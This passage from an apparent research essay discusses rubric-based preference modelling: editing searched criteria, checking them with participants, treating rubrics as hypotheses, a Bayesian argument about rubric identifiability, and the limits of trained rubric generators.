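People can also read the criteria and change them, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. Someone who finds the criterion about redundant information can delete it before using the rubric to label more data. Under a majority vote, this removes exactly one vote from each pair where the criterion applied. The judge may still favour redundant responses because of its own training, so it is worth rerunning it on those pairs after the deletion.

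The people who made the choices can also check the criteria. *From Weights to Words* (2026) fitted a preference model to each participant's choices and expressed the model's three most important dimensions as sentences. The participant affirmed or removed each sentence, and the researchers used the answers to adjust the model. A search for criteria could include this procedure, although a participant might remove an accurate but unflattering sentence.

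A searched rubric is perhaps best used as a list of hypotheses. For example, the rubric for the PRISM group that preferred Mistral-7b is mostly about concision. Researchers could test whether the group's members prefer concise answers by showing them long and short versions of the same answer from several models. Findeis and colleagues warn that until someone does so, people could pick whichever criteria support their prejudices about a group.

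### Whether a trained generator explains more

Latent-variable training seems better suited to explanation, because its model treats the rubric as the cause of the label. But that is an assumption of the model, and fitting the labels doesn't confirm it. For two rubrics $r_1$ and $r_2$ that could lie behind the same set of labels, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(r_1\mid\text{labels})}{p(r_2\mid\text{labels})}=\frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)}\prod_i\frac{p(o_i\mid x_i,a_i,b_i,r_1)}{p(o_i\mid x_i,a_i,b_i,r_2)}.$$

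If one rubric rewards length, the other rewards detail, and every label is equally probable under both, each factor in the product is 1. The labels then provide no reason to change the relative probability of the two rubrics. If a model gave the detail rubric twice the probability of the length rubric before training, its preference for detail reflects its earlier training rather than the annotators' judgements.

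A rubric generator has one advantage over ICAI's proposer. It receives only the prompt, so it can't tailor its criteria to a particular winner. But over many training examples, the reward can still train it to favour incidental features that winners tend to share. Li and colleagues tried training a generator directly on the gap between human and model writing, which rewards criteria that penalise a model's habits, as their search did. In ReVeR, reinforcement learning on preference labels raised accuracy slightly but moved the rubrics further from those of experts.

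Training may help criteria transfer between models when the criteria it produces are concrete. Two models are more likely to agree on whether an answer is 144 than on whether it is "meaningful". EvoLM's rubrics improved the verdicts of a larger judge than the one used in training. But training the judge as well, as Rubric-ARM does, can make the criteria more dependent on a particular executor.

A generator's rubrics are also harder to test by intervention. If a search returns thirty criteria, a researcher can write edited responses for each one and ask people to choose again. A generator produces thousands of criteria, so the researcher would first have to group them into a few general ones and then check that the generator's verdicts depend on those.
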